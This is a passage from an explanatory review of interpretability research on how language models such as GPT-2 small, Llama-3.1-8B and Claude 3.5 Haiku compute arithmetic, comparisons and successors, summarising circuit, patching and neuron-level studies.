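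Baeumel and colleagues did not study multiplication, which is harder to split into a separate calculation for each digit. In a sum without carrying, each digit of the answer depends on one pair of digits. In 12 × 13 = 156, the tens digit is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, which uses all four digits. A model that handles sums one digit at a time would need additional mechanisms for products, which may be one reason multiplication needs so many more attention heads.

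### Arithmetic compared with grammar

Comparing arithmetic with grammar gives a sense of scale, because they have much less in common than addition and multiplication do. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections between components that mattered most, replaced the activations along the rest with those from a different prompt, and tested the model on all ten tasks. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the intact model, and 0 means it preserves nothing useful.

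These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit found for | Arithmetic | Spelling out an expression | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The arithmetic circuit is useless for choosing between "is" and "are". It works almost as well on arithmetic problems written in words, scoring 0.53, so the separation isn't simply between digits and words. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language rely on largely separate circuits.

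The separation is weaker in the other direction. The agreement circuit recovers 0.24 on arithmetic, 40% of what arithmetic's own circuit recovers. The circuit for spelling out an expression, which requires no calculation, recovers 80%. Some of these connections probably perform general functions, such as moving tokens to the last position. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few important connections may support several tasks, so circuits with little overlap are not necessarily independent.

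Arithmetic operations are probably much less separate from each other than arithmetic is from grammar, but the two studies don't allow a precise comparison. Kisako and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one component, so addition and multiplication could use entirely different neurons in a layer without affecting the result. Their arithmetic problems also mixed addition, subtraction and multiplication.

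### Are single neurons the right unit?

Counting shared neurons makes sense only if a neuron has a fairly consistent role. In 2023, Anthropic argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. On that view, a neuron that matters for both addition and multiplication might have an unrelated function in each.

Two publications from late 2026 defend the neuron as a unit of analysis. In one of them, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the number depends on what counts as one job.

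In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same for both. Similarly, if a neuron promotes 256 for both a sum and a product, that doesn't mean the two calculations are the same.

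Even if neurons are easy to interpret, a model may need many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The 1.5% that suffices for one operation in Llama-3-8B is small by comparison, probably because the task is narrow.

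The distinction between poles matters for arithmetic because Nikankin and colleagues counted whole neurons in their lists. In Llama models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) when the model adds and (1, −1) when it multiplies. The operations share both neurons but only one pole, the first neuron's positive one. The two activation patterns are at right angles, so a later layer could separate the operations completely. The directions that the operations use could therefore be much more separate than the 70% overlap in neurons suggests.

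## Do greater-than and successor use the same circuit?

In GPT-2 small, the circuits for greater-than and successor share their late MLPs and a few attention heads, but most of their heads differ. The studies that identified these circuits used different prompts and measures of success, which probably explthe much of the difference and some of the overlap.

### How GPT-2 predicts a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model has to supply two more digits, and anything above 32 is a sensible answer. They measured performance as the probability of all valid years minus the probability of all invalid ones:

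$$\sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

Here $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the ending $y$. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

They found the circuit with *path patching*, which changes a component's output only along a chosen route, whereas ordinary activation patching changes what every later component receives. Path patching can therefore separate a component's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through later layers. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, so a component that normally promotes years after 32 would promote years after 01 instead.

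The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, with 12 heads each. Seven heads bring the start year to the last position: 5.1 (layer 5, head 1), 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. Their outputs tend to point towards the token for the start year, which would be a wrong answer.

The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 turn this into a preference for later years. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of all later years, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50. MLP 8 acts mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, patching the direct route lowered performance by 56%, and patching the route through later MLPs lowered it by 16%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which uses this circuit as a reference, groups all four MLPs as a "Greater-Than Computer" that directly boosts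 later years, a description that fits MLP 10 much better than MLP 8.

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Hanna and colleagues gave the circuit the real start year and the rest of the model 01. Performance was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. When they gave the circuit 01 and the rest of the model the real year, performance fell to −36.6%. It was negative because the model acted as if the war began in 1701 and favoured early years, which are wrong for most prompts. The circuit therefore controls which year the model compares against.

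We learn less from the experiment about why the model chooses a later year at all. Both versions of the prompt say that something "lasted from" one year to another, so a component that responds to those words has the same activation in both. Swapping its activations therefore changes nothing, even if that component makes the model favour later years.

### Why one neuron is not enough

A neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation. The start year can therefore change how strongly the neuron directly affects the possible end years, but not the pattern of that effect. The correct pattern, however, depends on the start year, since 50 is a valid ending after 32 but not after 60.

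Several neurons can together produce the right pattern of scores. Suppose four neurons lower the scores of 02–20, 21–40, 41–60 and 61–80 respectively, and each becomes active once the start year passes the end of its range. If the start year is 1765, the first three would be active and would lower the scores of every year up to 60. The scores of 61 to 65 would still be too high, but neurons with narrower ranges could lower them.

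Patching most of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons one at a time has almost no effect. One of the most important neurons always promotes later years, while another does nothing when the start year is between about 10 and 50. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one. This combination of imprecise neurons is similar to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic in Llama-3-8B.

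### Erasing the year

The activations entering these MLPs are ordered by start year, which suggests that the model could use a magnitude encoding to compare years. But performance hardly changed when Hanna and colleagues removed the principal components that show this order.

They also used LEACE, a method that makes a chosen property impossible to predict with a linear model while changing activations as little as possible. Erasing the start year from the heads' output lowered performance only from 81.7% to 64.7%, whereas giving the circuit the wrong year lowered it to −36.6%. Information about the year must therefore still reach the MLPs after the erasure, either in the heads' output or by another route.

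If the method treats the year as a quantity, it removes only one direction from the activations. The position on the circle of period 10 would mostly survive, as would anything else that identifies 32 as a particular token. If the method treats each year as a separate label, it makes the average activation the same for every start year, so only subtler differences remain.

A model that has memorised which years follow each start year can predict a later year without encoding magnitude. Hanna and colleagues consider this possible, and think the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The erasure is at least evidence against the simplest account, in which the MLPs read the year's size from a single direction.

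### How GPT-2 continues a sequence

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for the successor circuit in the same model. Their prompts used numerals, number words and months, all within the range 1 to 12. One prompt lists people born in February, March and April, then ends with "Madison was born in". They measured performance as the score of the correct next item minus the score of the last item in the prompt. They took replacement activations from prompts with random items of the same kind, such as 8 1 4 instead of 1 2 3. They then removed components one by one and kept those whose removal made performance fall below 80%.

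Four heads matter for all three kinds of sequence. Head 0.1 has the largest average effect on the circuits, but it probably responds to repeated patterns in general, such as the repeated wording of these prompts. The other three are more specific to sequences. Head 4.4 seems to detect that items are in order. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, the months attended to earlier months, but the numerals did not attend to earlier numerals. Head 7.11 carries this information to the last position, where head 9.1 attends strongly to the latest item.

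MLP 9 appears to be mainly responsible for finding the next item. Lan and colleagues read off the model's top prediction after each layer. For "8 9 10 11", it was 11 after MLP 8 and 12 after MLP 9. The prediction changed from the last item to the next at this same point in 99.7% of the numeral prompts, 97% of the month prompts and 91% of the number-word prompts.

The table shows how much performance changed when they removed each component, either from the circuit alone or from the intact model:

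| Component | Removed from | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.1 | circuit | −44% | −79% | −52% |
| Head 0.1 | intact model | −5% | −92% | −30% |
| Head 4.4 | circuit | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| Head 4.4 | intact model | −13% | −52% | −54% |
| Head 7.11 | circuit | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| Head 7.11 | intact model | −47% | −62% | −47% |
| Head 9.1 | circuit | −35% | −28% | −43% |
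| Head 9.1 | intact model | −9% | −30% | −44% |
| MLP 9 | intact model | −71% | −84% | −84% |

Heads 0.1 and 9.1 matter much less for numerals when the rest of the model is present, probably because other components can take over.

The three circuits are not interchangeable. The numerals circuit keeps 48% of the model's performance on number words, and the months circuit keeps 44% on numerals. On months, the numerals circuit reaches 114% of the intact model's performance, which can happen when some of the removed components made the right answer less likely.

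Lan and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-2-7B. When they set all the heads in each of its sequence circuits to zero, about 80 to 90 of its 1,024 heads, the model failed on 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20–33% when they removed 100 random heads. Arithmetic and counting may therefore share components. But removing so many important heads could damage many other abilities, so a test on an unrelated task would help show how specific the effect is.

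### Successor heads

Head 9.1 is what Gould, Ong and colleagues call a successor head in *Successor Heads* (2023). They tested heads directly from the model's weights by passing a token such as "Monday" through the first MLP and then a single head, and checking whether the result favoured "Tuesday" over every other day. A successor head passes this test for more than half of the numbers, days, months, letters and other ordered tokens they tried. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but none in GPT-2 Large.

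To find out what these tokens have in common, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In Pythia-1.4B, they found ten "mod-10" features, one for each last digit. The feature for 2 is present in 2, 32, 172, "February" and "twelve". A linear classifier trained to read the last digit of numerals gave the right digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, including number words and months. These features resemble the circle of period 10.

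When Gould and colleagues subtracted the mod-10 feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the successor head favoured "eighth". Edits that raised the digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20–29 and 53% for months. Edits that lowered it often failed, because successor heads favour items after the input over items before it. The mod-10 features do not produce this bias on their own, so the heads must use other information about order, which a magnitude encoding could supply.

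A successor head can also contribute to greater-than. Gould and colleagues ablated the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text and classified the predictions that became worse. When they replaced only the head's direct contribution to the output with contributions from other passages, succession accounted for 33% of the damage, acronyms for 11%, copying for 11% and greater-than for 10%. They counted a case as greater-than if the right answer came later in the sequence but was not the successor, such as "third" after "first".

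The pattern was different for the head's effect through later components. When the head's output was replaced with its average, greater-than accounted for 12% of that damage and succession for 6.5%. The head may therefore supply the next item directly and also pass on information that later layers use to favour larger numbers.

### What do the two circuits share?

Head 0.1 is in all three successor circuits, and also in an extended greater-than circuit that Hanna and colleagues traced back to the input. The table lists the other main heads in the GPT-2 small circuits:

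| Heads | Greater-than | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8, 9.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 8.11 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 7.10 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5.1, 5.5, 6.9 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4.4, 7.11 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.5 | no | yes | yes | no |

The numerals circuit has 14 heads and the original greater-than circuit has seven, but they share only two. Two sets of these sizes chosen at random from the model's 144 heads would share two or more about 14% of the time. Lan and colleagues also examined greater-than sequences and found more differences than overlaps.

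Head 9.1's role in both tasks is still unlikely to be a coincidence, because its behaviour suits both. It attends to the latest number, and for an input of 78 it most strongly promotes 79, 80 and 81. All three are valid end years after 1778, and 79 is the successor. This may be why it had the clearest direct effect of any head on the greater-than prediction.

MLPs 8 to 11 also matter for both tasks, but each contains thousands of neurons, so the two tasks could use different neurons in the same MLP. Neither study compared the neurons used for the two tasks.

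Lan and colleagues' metric makes greater-than hard to distinguish from succession. They compared the scores of 5 and 4 after the sequence 1 2 3 4. A component that raises the scores of all numbers above 4 equally widens this gap as much as one that raises only the score of 5 by the same amount. Comparing 5 with 6 would isolate succession, because a component that raises the scores of all larger numbers equally would not change that gap. The model does give the exact successor the highest score, so some part of it must make this distinction, but the ablations do not show whether MLP 9 is responsible.

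However, the prompts may exaggerate the differences between the circuits. A sentence about a war contains one start year, so the model has no sequence to detect. When Hanna and colleagues used the prompt "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", where YY stands for any two digits, the original greater-than circuit recovered only 67.8% of performance. Adding MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 raised this to 90.3%. Both heads belong to all three successor circuits, so they probably handle sequences in general, not just succession.

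One result suggests that the two tasks use separate circuits. Given "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", GPT-2 should answer 05, but on prompts like this it often adds one instead of two, somewhat like a successor function. Hanna and colleagues report that it used entirely different heads and MLPs from the greater-than circuit. This is hard to reconcile with the overlap at head 9.1 and MLP 9, unless GPT-2 treats four-digit years differently from the numbers 1 to 12.

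A fair comparison would use nearly identical prompts, such as "The number after 32 is" and "A number bigger than 32 is", in a model that can complete both. Patching between the two prompts would identify the components that select the task. The same experiment could test whether greater-than and successor are similar in Qwen2.5-Math because they share computation.

### When GPT-2 fails to separate tasks

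GPT-2 small uses the greater-than circuit even when the correct year is a smaller number. For "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it favours years after 1732. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which should count down. In both cases, Hanna and colleagues recovered over 90% of this behaviour with the greater-than circuit alone, and disrupting the circuit improved the answers.

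GPT-2 may use the greater-than circuit almost by default when it predicts years. After a short list of random years, it mostly predicts a number larger than the last one, using the same circuit. This preference fades as the list grows and disappears after about 20 numbers. Ordinary text usually mentions a start year before an end year, so favouring later years would help the model predict its training text.

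Other wordings do activate different components. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", GPT-2 uses another set of heads and MLPs and repeats the start year. It can therefore distinguish this prompt from the one about a war, but it still doesn't give a smaller number. Since GPT-2 showed no working less-than mechanism on any of these prompts, its mistake on "ended … started" could come from misidentifying the task or from having no better circuit.

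### Different functions inside one head

Even if greater-than and successor both use head 9.1, they may use different parts of it. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split heads and MLPs with *singular value decomposition*, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece links one direction $u_i$ to another direction $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The $u$ directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the $v$ directions. Ahmad and colleagues gave each piece a weight between 0 and 1, then optimised the weights to keep the model's predictions while removing as many pieces as possible.

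On the greater-than task, removing about 95% of the pieces of GPT-2 small left the overall distribution of predictions fairly close to the original. But the exact-match score was only 0.33, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 on two language tasks. Greater-than has many valid answers, so the reduced model may often have chosen a different valid year.

In head 9.1, several of the pieces that determine attention pick out the start year. Two of them give it the highest attention in at least 99.8% of prompts. Another does so in 91%, but the optimisation reduced its weight almost to zero. So a piece can respond to the right token without being necessary to the model.

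These pieces mostly do the same job, since they all direct attention to the same year. The evidence for different functions is clearer in head 9.6, which helps GPT-2 work out which person receives something in a sentence. One of its pieces separates names from actions, and another responds strongly to names, especially when they first appear. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish what each piece causes.

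Both greater-than and successor require head 9.1 to attend to the latest number, so we should expect its attention to be similar in the two tasks. The pieces of the head that determine its output would therefore be more informative than those that determine its attention. If the two tasks needed different output pieces, the head would contain two separable functions.

### Comparing numbers in larger models

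Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". This task differs from completing a year because the model receives both numbers and only has to answer yes or no. All six models were right at least 98% of the time. A model that compared only the first digits and guessed when they matched would be right about 94% of the time on random four-digit numbers, so the six models must use more than the first digit.

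In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 passes information to heads 24.5 and 24.7. One mainly drives a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other mainly drives a neuron that promotes "No". Shifting activations along the main direction of either head's output often reversed the answer. Bhardia and colleagues found similar circuits in the other Qwen models and concluded that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B spread the task across many heads.

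Their head scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama. The table shows how much of the difference between a "Yes" prompt and a "No" prompt they restored by patching one head:

| Model | Strongest head | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

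By this measure, the strongest head stands out more in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B. The main evidence that Llama uses a different mechanism is that its top two principal components separate "Yes" from "No" before the strongest head acts, whereas in the Qwen models they do so only afterwards. But Lampinen and colleagues showed that the top components can miss information that a network uses, so a linear probe on the earlier layers would be a better test of whether the Qwen heads create the signal or amplify one that is already there.

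*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a comparison mechanism with two stages. A single direction for numbers controls the model's comparisons, and one attention head in layer 14 plays a causal role. Neurons then write the answer along another single direction. This mechanism is closer to reading sizes from a number line than anything the erasure test revealed in GPT-2 small. Such a line may be more useful for comparing two given numbers than for just naming a later year.

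## When does a model reuse one calculation across tasks?

To answer "What month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 in layer 18 of its 32 layers, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the same small group of neurons does most of the addition for months, weekdays, times of day and plain sums such as "6+8=".

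Llama could have used a more direct method. Language models represent months as points on a circle in calendar order, so it could have started at August and moved six steps around the circle, where the step from December to January is the same as any other.

Llama's mistakes suggest that it doesn't work this way. When the number of the month and the number of months to add come to 12 or less, Llama is always right. When they come to more than 12, it is right 55% of the time. Some of those questions involve periods of up to two years, which are harder in general, but even for periods of a year or less it is right only about two thirds of the time. Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle of months at the last position of the prompt, where the answer emerges. They could not find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. But they searched only the top five principal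 components, so they could have missed a circle in the others.

### Finding a variable inside the model

To follow the calculation, Feucht and colleagues had to find where Llama stores the starting month, the number of months to add (the *offset*) and the answer. They used *distributed alignment search*, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Researchers first write a hypothesis about the steps of a calculation, with a named variable for each quantity. The method then searches for a subspace of the activations that behaves like one of the variables.

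The test is a form of activation patching that copies only the part of an activation inside the subspace. If $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ the one from another prompt, and the columns of $R$ are orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R\,(R^\top h' - R^\top h)$$

In the two-value example from the first section, size ran along u = (0.6, 0.8) and the task along v = (0.8, −0.6). The number 3 under addition was (2.6, 1.8), and the number 4 under multiplication would be (1.6, 3.8). Copying the whole second activation over the first would change both the number and the task. Copying only its component along u gives (2.6, 1.8) + (4 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6), which is the number 4 under addition.

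In a real model, researchers have to search for u. They start with arbitrary directions and adjust them, keeping the model's parameters fixed, until patching has the effect the hypothesis predicts. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the hypothesis and in the network.

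Feucht and colleagues ran the search separately for each task, using 3,584 pairs of prompts, and tested the results on 512 others. The best subspaces had between 8 and 16 dimensions, out of 4,096. These are their scores around the MLP in layer 18:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
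| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For plain sums, the starting point and offset are the two numbers being added. They are harder to separate than the inputs of the other tasks, perhaps because Llama has already begun to combine them.

A subspace can score highly without containing a finished result. For example, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode a relation between two words but actually encoded the words themselves. Llama's "answer" subspace could likewise contain the month and the offset before the model has added them. But the score for the starting month drops by about 80 points after the layer 18 MLP, so by then the month is no longer available separately.

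### Moving a sum from one task to another

Four tasks could use the same layer without sharing a calculation, so Feucht and colleagues copied results from one task to another, using the two tasks' combined answer subspaces. If Llama treats month questions as sums, patching the result of "6+8=" into any month question should produce February.

Patching from sums into each of the other tasks gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, it did about as well as Llama normally does, whereas guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

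In the other direction, patching the result from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt makes Llama output 14, not 2 or February. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but patching them into an addition prompt produces different numbers. Llama therefore hasn't yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12.

This intervention gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because month questions never involve the hundreds digit. The largest possible sum was 36, for 24 months after December.

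Llama answers some month questions incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the correct answer is June. In 63% of interventions from these questions, the addition prompt produced the correct sum. In those cases, Llama had done the addition but failed to convert the result into a month.

These experiments are stronger evidence of a shared calculation than the scores within each task. The search for the month subspace optimized only for correct months, and the search for the sum subspace used only sums, so there would be no reason to expect either subspace to work on the other task unless the model already used similar directions for both.

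### How 28 neurons add

Layer 18 adds with Fourier features, which encode a number as positions on several circles. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle and ignoring full turns. For the question "four hours after 18:00", the calculation is:

| Period | Angle for 18 | Angle for 4 | Sum of angles | Resulting position | Numbers at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
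| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, … |

The first three circles show that the answer ends in 2, and the fourth rules out 12 and 32.

A neuron cannot add angles directly, because it receives the coordinates of a point on a circle and not the angle itself. For two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, one coordinate of the result is

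$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

This requires multiplying a value that depends on one number by a value that depends on the other. Llama's neurons can do so because each computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one sum mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the offset. In one of these neurons, the first sum responds to starting times that are multiples of five, and the second to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Each neuron then adds an arrow to its circle, and together the arrows point to roughly the right position.

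To find these neurons, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the answer subspace for sums. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18's MLP, about 0.2% of the total, exceeded a threshold that the researchers chose by eye. By the same measure, 16 neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's response repeats with its period as the sum increases, and the group writes to the circle with the same period.

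The ablations show how much of the layer's work these neurons do. For the three calendar and clock tasks, the table covers offsets of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | Without all the other neurons in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

Removing 28 neurons does far more damage than removing the other 14,000 or so. But all four tasks involve addition, so the table doesn't show whether the neurons also matter for anything else.

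The neurons with short periods make the result more precise. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with a period of 2, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

The 28 neurons are probably not the whole mechanism. In the 18:00 example, the circles in the table cannot distinguish 22:00 from 02:00, and the neurons with periods of 50 and 100 hardly respond to that prompt. Llama must get the missing information elsewhere, perhaps from other neurons or from what earlier layers added to the stream. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. When they kept only the 28, most errors on plain sums occurred when both numbers were large.

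### Changing the sum by hand

Feucht and colleagues also tried to set the sum directly. They trained linear probes on plain sums to find the directions of each circle, then used those directions to change the activations in other tasks. In "four months after March", for example, the sum is 7. Changing the activations to match the position for 6 on every circle should change the answer from July to June.

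On average, this steering shifted the answers towards the chosen target in all four tasks. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied widely between prompts. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Goodfire's account for general readers, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote because of the amplification.

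The steering shows that directions found in plain sums can affect answers about months. It is weaker evidence that the circles determine those answers in normal use, because other information seems to outweigh them at their natural size. The patching experiments avoid this problem because they copy activations at the size the model produced.

Weekdays fit the account less well. Patching from weekday questions into sums gave numbers that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but the two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10 and the following Monday is 12. They steered weekdays only on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, where 0 and 10 are the same point, so counting from Saturday as 0 or as 10 gives the same positions. It remains unclear why Monday would be 5.

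### What is different in each task?

In this mechanism, the task-specific steps come before and after the addition. Llama first has to turn August or 18:00 into a number. After adding, it has to turn 14 into February in a month question or 14:00 in an hours question, and leave it as 14 in a sum. The same patched sum produces a different kind of answer in each task, so the information that determines the kind of answer must lie outside the patched subspace.

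Llama makes most of its mistakes on months in the conversion after the addition. Its accuracy is 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

When two tasks need different operations on the same numbers, information about the operation has to arrive before the model finishes the calculation. Given 5 and 3, for example, the model has to produce 8 for a sum and 2 for a difference. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) traced when this information arrives in Llama-3 8B, using short word problems. Information about the operation reached the last token position in layers 13 and 14, the numbers followed in layers 15 and 16, and the model computed the answer from layer 18.

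The researchers then transferred an operation without its numbers by patching activations from a problem about unknown quantities, whose answer was x − y, into a problem whose answer was 5 + 3. From layer 13 onwards, 2 (the result of 5 − 3) became more likely and 8 less likely, and by layer 15, 2 was the more likely answer. The first problem contained no numbers, so only the operation can have come from it. Multiplication and division transferred in the same way, and the wording of the two problems made little difference.

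A model can therefore use the same addition for months and hours, because only the meaning of the numbers differs. Addition and subtraction are different calculations, but they could still share some steps. Subtracting on a circle means turning the other way, so a model could reuse its addition neurons if an earlier layer flipped the sign of one coordinate of the second number. This wouldn't work for multiplication, because the angle of a product is not the sum or difference of the two numbers' angles. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as "four months before July", so we don't know whether the 28 neurons are also used for subtraction. Testing this would be useful because the most important neurons for different operations in Llama-3-8B overlap only partly.

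They also studied only one model. Other models have similar circles, but they may not use them for dates and times.

### Two paths to a sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses parts of its addition mechanism in even more varied contexts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of it in which 30 million *features* replace the neurons. Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. They traced how features affect each other in the copy, then checked the results by changing some of the features in the original model.

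"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model it studied computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One adds approximate sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other adds the exact last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum that ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the next number was the end time of a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, which is minute 45. In a list of references, it helped predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The number 1959 doesn't appear in the text, so the model has to work out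 what to add before adding. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 directly promote 9. But features that detect the type of expression help pass the 9 on to the multiplication, and the model answers 27. As in Llama, the model computes the sum in the same way each time, and the context determines how the model uses it.

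The two models combine similar information. Llama's circles of period 2, 5 and 10 give the last digit, and its longer periods give a rough size. The main difference is that the Claude features resemble entries in an addition table, with separate features for different pairs of last digits, while Llama's neurons handle all pairs by rotation. The methods may partly explain this difference. The features in the copy are active on few inputs by design, so a single rotation might appear as many separate entries. Researchers could test this by using both methods on the same model.

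The evidence from Claude is also less systematic. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes. These examples show that Claude reuses addition features in unexpected places, but not how often.

### When a model fails to reuse what it has

A model that can add doesn't always use the same mechanism when the problem looks different. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They estimated how much each neuron affected the model's answer and kept the top 1% for each format. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either, which converts to these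 shares of each list:

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits | Share of neurons also on the digits list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Two random lists would share about 1%, so the models reuse some neurons, but most of each list is different. Models with more overlap between English and digits were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. Similarly, on single problems, the answer was almost always wrong when the neurons for digits contributed little, and more likely to be right, though still often wrong, when they contributed more. This is consistent with the month questions in which Llama finds the correct sum but gives the wrong month.

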